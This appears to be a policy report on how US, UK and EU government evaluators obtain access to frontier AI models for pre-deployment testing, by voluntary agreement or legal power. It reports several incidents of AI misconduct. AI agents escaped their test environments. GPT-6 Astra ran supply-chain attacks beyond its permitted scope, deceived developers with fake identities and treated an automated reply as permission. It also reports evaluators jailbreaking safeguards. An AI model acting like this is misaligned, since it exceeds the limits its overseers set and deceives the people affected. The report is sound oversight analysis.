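# Voluntary access agreements and statutory information powers for government AI evaluators

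## What government evaluators need and the two ways of getting it

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to block that help. Most of the private companies that build these models keep their strongest ones on their own servers, so an evaluator has to get the model, and a lot of information about it, from the company. The company can agree to provide them, or a law can require it to. The United States and the United Kingdom rely on agreement. The European Union has a law, the AI Act, whose enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do a wide range of distinct tasks) began on 2 August 2026.

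Open-weight models are a partial exception. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can download and run the model, so a government evaluator doesn't need to ask for access. But the evaluator still doesn't know how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found.

### The three bodies

The American evaluator has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it signed its 2026 agreements with developers under that name. By late October 2026 it had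 become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The likely reason for the last change is an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

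CAISI measures and advises, but it does not issue licences or fines. It is also small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

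The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government broke up that department and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). It has more money and staff than CAISI but no more legal authority. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

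The AI Office, which the European Commission created within itself in January 2024, supervises the companies that the AI Act calls providers, meaning those that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market. The Act puts the most capable models in a class "with systemic risk". Their providers must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. CAISI and UK AISI want to know what a model can do, but the AI Office also has to find out whether the company has obeyed the law, and what a developer tells it can be used in a case against that developer.

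### What an evaluation takes

The first thing evaluators need is the model, in the version that customers will get or something very close to it. They would like it early enough to test before public release (a pre-deployment evaluation), when their findings can still change the product before users have it.

Evaluators also need a second copy of the model with the refusals and filters reduced or removed. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Someone who persuades the model to answer, or steals its weights, can still get that knowledge. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators still need the ordinary version to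 test the safeguards themselves.

Evaluators also need enough queries and time, which are easy to underrate. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, has 600 questions, and FedScoop reports that Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. A single pass through this one test in one field therefore takes about 18,000 answers. Serious evaluators also try different prompts, give the model tools, and sometimes train it further to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. An evaluator with a tight cap on queries, or only four days before launch, may report that a model is weak because it couldn't do enough of this work.

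Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, much as a pupil does well on a leaked exam. The developer can read any question sent to a model on its servers, which is one reason it matters whether evaluators can run the model elsewhere. According to NIST, the American agreements support testing in classified environments.

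Besides access to the model, an evaluator needs technical documents on how the developer trained it, what safeguards surround it and which tools it can use. The evaluator also needs the developer's own test results, partly to avoid repeating work and partly because companies' standards differ. The Commons committee heard evidence that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A statement that a model "passed" therefore means little until the evaluator knows which threshold the developer used.

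A government evaluator also needs people at the company who will answer questions. When a test run fails, the cause may be the model, the evaluator's software or a filter the company didn't mention. An engineer at the company can often identify the cause in ten minutes, even when the documentation doesn't cover it.

These documents and conversations cannot replace access to the model, because a company can only share what it knows. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, made this point about a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environments. She told reporters that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that her staff had learned of some cases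 from the press.

### Black-box and deeper access

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, usually through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. DualChem needs only this kind of access, and it found that models answered most of the chemistry questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse where the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". Explaining why the models behave this way is harder and requires more than their outputs.

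Deeper access adds what the developer normally keeps to itself: the model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before it answers), its internal states, its weights, the code around it, or the time of the staff who built it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the evaluation of agents, gave the Associated Press an example of why this access matters, in which an agent books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists will pass the agent even if it made a serious mistake on the way, and only the full set of steps shows the mistake. An evaluator that runs the agent in its own test environment can record most of those steps without help, but it can't record the reasoning between them if the developer hides it. The reasoning trace may let the evaluator distinguish an agent that misread a web page from one that noticed it was in a test and took a shortcut.

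Developers have reason to hesitate over this, because weights and code are trade secrets and each additional copy could be stolen. EU law nonetheless allows access well beyond black-box testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It is still unclear how far the Commission will go in practice. In a workshop notice, the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought expert advice on "embedded" evaluations. The industry uses that word for evaluators who work inside the developer.

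### Agreement and statute

Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer gives a government body model access or information that no law requires it to give. The agreement is often a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation that a court will not usually enforce. Under a statutory information power, legislation allows a government body to require documents, answers or model access, with a penalty for refusal or false answers.

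Access under a voluntary agreement can stop without anyone breaking a rule. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* repeated the report. UK AISI had no legal right to demand access. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he did not promise that this would last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

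People often describe such arrangements as "formal" or "informal" without distinguishing whether the arrangement is written down, whether it is legally binding, and whether anyone punishes a refusal. Many arrangements have some of these features but not others.

A written arrangement is not necessarily binding. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most capable of their day), but it had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the Commission has published it. Providers have binding duties whether or not they sign the code, and signing is one way to show that they meet those duties.

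A contract binds the company that signs it, but a breach normally leads to a civil claim for damages rather than a fine. Under EU law, the AI Office can send a "simple" request for information about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model rather than the model itself. The company has no duty to reply, but if it does, it risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By contrast, a request for access to a general-purpose model is made in writing, binds the provider, and must state the fine for failing to comply.

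So "is it voluntary?" is too blunt a question to ask of a regime. More useful ones are these:

- Who may ask: a research institute, a regulator, or outside experts acting for one?
- What may they ask for? A login to the public product and a safeguards-off copy of an unreleased model both count as "access".
- When may they ask: before release, or only once the model is on the market?
- What happens if the developer refuses, or simply takes its time?
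- How does anyone check the answers? A refusal is at least visible, and a misleading document may not be.
- What may follow from a finding? It could be a private note to the company, a published report, or an order to change or withdraw the model.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order that leads to the US AISI.
- November 2023: The UK government establishes UK AISI.
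- January 2024: The European Commission creates the AI Office.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 29 August 2024: The US AISI announces memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- February 2025: UK AISI swaps "Safety" for "Security" in its name.
- June 2025: The US AISI becomes CAISI.
- 10 July 2025: The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
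- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 22 July 2026: The UK government announces UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines, takes effect.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, by the dating of Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq gives 29 August.
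- September 2026: Bloomberg reports the White House instruction to withhold new models.
- 12 October 2026: The British AI minister announces that UK AISI is testing the latest models.
- October 2026: The UK government proposes a legal power to inspect AI companies and test their products, in a new clause to a cybersecurity bill, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.
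- 6 November 2026: The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents.
- 18 November 2026: The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law and policy.
- End of November 2026: Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them evaluation by UK AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

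## Access by agreement in the United States

NIST's evaluators have never had a legal right to see a model before its release, so they have had to ask developers for access. Five have agreed, on terms that very few people outside the negotiations have read.

### The memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US AISI announced two memoranda of understanding, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST said each memorandum would give the institute access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the company would also research how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

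Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop pointed out that the memoranda went further because they let officials examine the models.

The companies also had reasons to like the arrangement. A day earlier, California's State Assembly had passed SB 1047, which would penalize developers that broke its safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement, saying it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, took this as a dig at the Californian bill and noted that a company would face no penalty for breaking a memorandum.

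Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda. Outsiders therefore can't check how much notice a company must give before a release, or whether evaluators may see a model's reasoning and weights or only its answers. They also don't know who decides that a model is "major", though Anthropic seems to have interpreted the word broadly, since the first joint test that NIST published covered an upgrade that kept its predecessor's name. It is also unclear whether the institute may publish findings without the company's consent, and whether a company must give notice before leaving the agreement.

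### What NIST can sign and what it can't demand

NIST can sign research agreements with companies, but it has no power to make a developer hand over a model. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, describes leading companies as partners "on a voluntary basis". CAISI's mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. The federal government's compulsory powers lie outside NIST. In January 2024, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make developers report their safety tests, according to Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

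If a developer turns CAISI down, the center can do little except wait for the model's release and buy access like any other customer, with the refusals and filters switched on.

The US AISI can offer developers expertise. For the o1 test described below, it brought in hacking specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and biology specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. A company can't easily hire people with all of this knowledge, because some of it is classified. Developers probably cooperate largely to get this expertise, and also to stay on good terms with a government that buys their products and could regulate them.

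The legal form of the agreements is not entirely clear. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, and a spokesperson used the same term in May 2026 for the revised versions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. But NIST also has a more formal instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together.

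NIST requires nearly every member of its AI Consortium, a group of organisations that helps it develop measurement methods, to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member may describe its role only in a paragraph that NIST has written, must name every employee who takes part, and must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. These rules show how NIST handles partners in general, but the Consortium doesn't evaluate commercial products, so they don't show what NIST agreed with OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has said publicly whether its agreements with those developers include a CRADA.

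The type of agreement affects how confidential data is protected. The federal law on CRADAs forbids an agency to disclose trade secrets that it gets from its partner. Under a plain memorandum, a developer would have to rely on the terms of the memorandum or a separate non-disclosure agreement, and on general rules such as the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information. These probably protect a developer well enough against a journalist's request for documents. They offer less protection against theft, which is also a concern for a developer that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

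In March 2026 NIST also announced a collaboration with OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse data that stays with its owner. The aim is to meet developers' security requirements while still producing sound science. NIST presented this as research towards voluntary standards, so it may not have changed how CAISI tests models under the agreements.

### The joint tests of late 2024

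Less than two months after the signing, the US AISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They then evaluated o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the evaluations show in unusual detail what the agreements delivered.

The Sonnet evaluation covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 evaluation covered only the first three subjects. The institutes left out safeguards, probably because the copy of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

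In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, which requires only black-box access. The evaluators' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a proposed command. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test of o1, each model had ten attempts at every task, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a task counted as solved in the headline score if any attempt succeeded.

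The main scores are percentages from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for one figure, which comes from the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). "Best other" is the best of the models the institutes ran for comparison.

| Test | New Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
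| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36 | 29 | 46 | 46 |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

O1's score of 46% at apprentice level comes from the technical report. NIST's web summary gives 36%, which may be a copying error, since 36% is Sonnet's score in the earlier summary.

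Several of these gaps are too small to be meaningful. On the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error on such a score is seven or eight points by the institutes' formula. The result for o1 is more interesting because it solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that none of the other models solved.

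In biology, only the US AISI published its findings. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. But when it was given specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, a result that a quick test without tools would have missed.

The US AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse). The UK AISI added jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes described this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

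In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a model "is safe or appropriate for release". Their tests covered a few subjects during what both reports call "a limited period of access", and neither report gives the number of days. Real users would have longer and would probably find better techniques. The institutes also spent far less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, so a better-funded attacker might get more out of the same model.

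The o1 test shows how a short testing window can distort a result. The early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they made more repairs using their practice tasks and ran the full set again. With a few days less, they might have had to publish the first run, and readers could have mistaken a faulty interface for a weak model. Even after the second run, US AISI and UK AISI made no claims about other versions of o1, including one better optimised for tools.

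The agreements let Anthropic and OpenAI see the findings before release, when they could still act on them. NIST published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model came out and the o1 results 13 days after. In the document that accompanied o1's release, OpenAI mentioned that the institutes had run tests but left out the results, so customers deciding on release day whether to trust o1 could not read them.

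### New terms under a new administration

When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, the Commerce Department also changed its role, making it industry's main point of contact in the government and concentrating its evaluations on national security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then assigned it seventeen tasks. Its work now included comparing American and foreign AI capabilities and measuring political bias in foreign models. Axios had reported early in the new presidency that officials expected a shift from safety to acceleration, but CAISI continued testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

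On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST disclosed in the same announcement that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect its new instructions from the commerce secretary and the Action Plan. NIST also gave more detail about the testing than it had in 2024. It said developers commonly supplied versions of their models with safeguards off, but did not say that the agreements required this. Staff from other agencies could take part in evaluations, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from across government, gave regular feedback. The agreements also allowed testing on classified systems.

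NIST counted "more than 40" evaluations to that date, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The count covers post-release assessments and other research as well as pre-deployment tests, and NIST did not break it down or list the models. It may also include models such as DeepSeek's, whose published weights CAISI could download without asking the developer. The count is therefore better evidence of how much evaluation CAISI did than of how often developers gave it access before release.

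Outsiders have neither the old text nor the new one, so they can judge how much the terms changed only by comparing NIST's descriptions of them. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks, ways to reduce them, and feedback prepared with UK AISI. In 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and international competition, and did not mention UK AISI. UK AISI lists a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the two institutes still worked together in 2026. But K3 is an open-weight model, so the joint test doesn't show whether the American institute still shares findings on unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

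The renegotiation shows a real weakness of voluntary access. An administration changed the purpose of the testing without a vote in Congress or a public draft, and it could do so again. This is a particular problem for anyone who cares about risks that the current administration does not rank highly.

Access did, however, survive the change of president. The new president disliked his predecessor's AI policy and could have ended the agreements, and the companies could have used the change as an excuse to leave. Instead, even without a statute, three more developers joined and testing moved into more sensitive settings. The companies also had to consent to the new terms, and there is no public sign that they resisted. So far, the agreements have kept evaluators and developers in contact, but have done less to settle what the evaluators look for.

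### The White House takes a larger role

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second voluntary channel and put other agencies in charge of it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified benchmark for identifying "covered frontier models" and a programme under which developers could bring such models to the government before release. NIST's director is only consulted, along with others, and the head of the NSA decides which models qualify. CAISI keeps a supporting role because the new assessments may build on its evaluations, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

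The executive order invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Thirty days is a maximum, so an offer of two days would also fit its terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Officials had earlier considered 90 days.

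The order also rules out reading it as authority for a compulsory licence or government approval before release, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes. The article suggests that taking part may become close to mandatory anyway, because a company that stays out risks harming its reputation and attracting the attention of national security officials. That is plausible, but such pressure works only while the White House chooses to apply it.

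A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not read the terms of either channel at that time.

The White House has played a bigger part since late September, but no public step has given the center legal power to demand models. In the accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to oversee those controls, an outside assessor, and a board committee to hear from the team and the assessor. The company brings in the assessor, which is not a government body. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the Center for AI Safety judges that the commitments hardly go beyond what leading developers had already promised, but says it "may make sense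 to codify these steps" later.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Within a week the force declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* mentions that declaration but cites no law requiring such reports. The article mainly covers a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn its request that developers not share new models with UK AISI before release. That request also had no evident legal force, but it still put British access in doubt.

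Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI Task Force, told CNBC on 12 October that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement. He did not announce a new testing power for the center, by then called CAISSI.

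The administration hired a director for the center in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why, the Associated Press reported. The reason is hard to determine because the agreements are secret. The developers may have gained a veto over publication when the agreements were renegotiated, the White House may have asked the center not to publish, or a small office without a permanent head may have fallen behind. Some critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to soften findings in deference to industry. Others thought those ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

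The companies that signed the September accord later agreed on deadlines with the White House. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls and hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. None of these deadlines requires a company to give CAISSI a model.

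## Access by agreement in the United Kingdom

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, and most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American. Even so, by 2026 it was testing unreleased models with safeguards off. The British government has published memoranda with three of the companies. In them the companies promise very little, and they give much more access than they promised.

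### Bletchley and Seoul

The institute's claim to early access dates from the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, the government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. On the second day, a group of governments and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models before and after release. They recorded this in a chair's statement, the host's summary of a meeting. They set no timetable and did not specify which versions a company would supply, how long the testers would have, or what would happen if a company released a model without waiting for the testers.

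In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They committed more cautiously on outside testing, agreeing that a company should take account of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, if they do at all.

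The Seoul text also refers to evaluations by a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered, and by other bodies that this government considers appropriate. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is the US government, so either company could keep all its Seoul commitments without giving UK AISI access to any model.

### The dispute of spring 2024

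In a February 2024 progress report, UK AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. That month, the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the institute for details, such as how long its tests would take and what feedback they would get. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception.

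Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't go through separate procedures in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of pre-deployment testing but said it was very hard to carry out.

The institute's announcement and Politico's report can both be true, because one cooperative company is enough to "begin" pre-deployment testing. Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023 (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, did not show whether pre-deployment testing had begun, because they covered five language models that the public was already using (UK AISI, 2024).

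Access improved over the next six months, probably in large part because of the American institute. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco in May. In August Anthropic and OpenAI signed their memoranda with the US AISI, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Joint testing partly addresses Clegg's complaint, because the developer prepares one version of the model and deals with both governments at once.

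By September 2025, UK AISI was describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and in November it published findings on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

### The three memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute at the time, signed separate memorandums with three developers in 2025: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*.

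| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Access to models | Not mentioned; research with UK AISI will "continue" | Not mentioned; cooperation "may include" a programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI |
| Legal effect | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |
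| Duration | None given | None given | 36 months |
| Ending it | No terms | No terms | No terms for leaving early |

Only Google DeepMind promised access to models, and nobody has defined "priority technical access". It could mean access before release, or only earlier access than others get after release. The parties also did not specify which version would be tested, how long testing would last, or how safeguards would be handled.

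Security testing is a small part of each of the three memoranda. Anthropic and DSIT planned to use AI in public services and to support startups. OpenAI agreed to look at investing in British data centres, and Google DeepMind agreed to look at supplying a "Gemini for Government" to departments. The memoranda do not use the government's large software purchases to obtain access. DSIT and Google DeepMind agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts, and the other two memoranda leave future procurement decisions open.

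All three memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements, and such agreements probably exist. The Google DeepMind memorandum covers personal data but not trade secrets, and a company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a written promise of confidentiality. If they do exist, the terms that matter to an evaluator are as hidden in Britain as in the United States.

An exit clause would have been useful even in a non-binding document, because a promise of three months' notice would have given the institute time to finish its tests and make other plans. The parties also did not provide for a government reorganisation, and DSIT ceased to exist in July 2026.

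Microsoft joined as the fourth developer in 2026. On 5 May, UK AISI announced a collaboration with the company, covering tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities. CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft the same day.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI had early access to it, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

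UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* draws its main results from a cyber range, a network of virtual machines on which people or models can practise attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

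UK AISI says less about the terms of access. It calls the model Mythos Preview without identifying the checkpoint (the version saved at a particular point in training). It capped each attempt on the range at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and gives no limit in hours. It doesn't state how many days it had access or whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards. Mythos Preview did attack the network when told to, so either its refusals were off or they didn't cover this kind of exercise.

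The institute acknowledges that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token cap, so a higher cap would probably have raised its score. The range had no defenders and did not penalize actions that would set off alarms in a real company, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

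A month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain a good part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but it is less likely to explain the three successes on Cooling Tower.

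An institute that had received only the first checkpoint would have kept believing that Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower. Anthropic had not publicly promised to send a second.

### GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off

UK AISI also tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release in September 2026. The model's cyber classifiers, which detect and block help with hacking, were switched off for the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats classifiers as an additional layer over the refusals trained into the model, so switching them off would not by itself remove those refusals.

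The institute tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions by giving it a security task in a simulated environment and telling it which systems it could attack. Astra often exceeded those limits by carrying out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally carried out these attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

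Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The institute could find this out only because it had a form of deeper access, which let it read Astra's reasoning as well as observe its actions.

The institute acknowledges, as its main limitation, that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could have affected the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it believes nobody will be hurt, or behave better if it suspects a test. Help Net Security gives no figure for the time allowed. UK AISI published the findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

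On 1 December, the institute published a more detailed account of a second test. It ran GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal, an administrator's password hash, in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

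TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI confirmed the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute disabled the models' safeguards and gave the models plenty of time. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A four-hour limit would have produced a score of zero, because the fastest run took more than five hours.

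Some of the caveats are serious. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The institute had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security staff were watching the network. But the institute also thinks better tools or a bigger budget could have improved the results. None of the caveats concerns access to the models, which suggests that by late 2026 OpenAI was giving the institute most of what it needed for this kind of test.

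### Why developers keep agreeing

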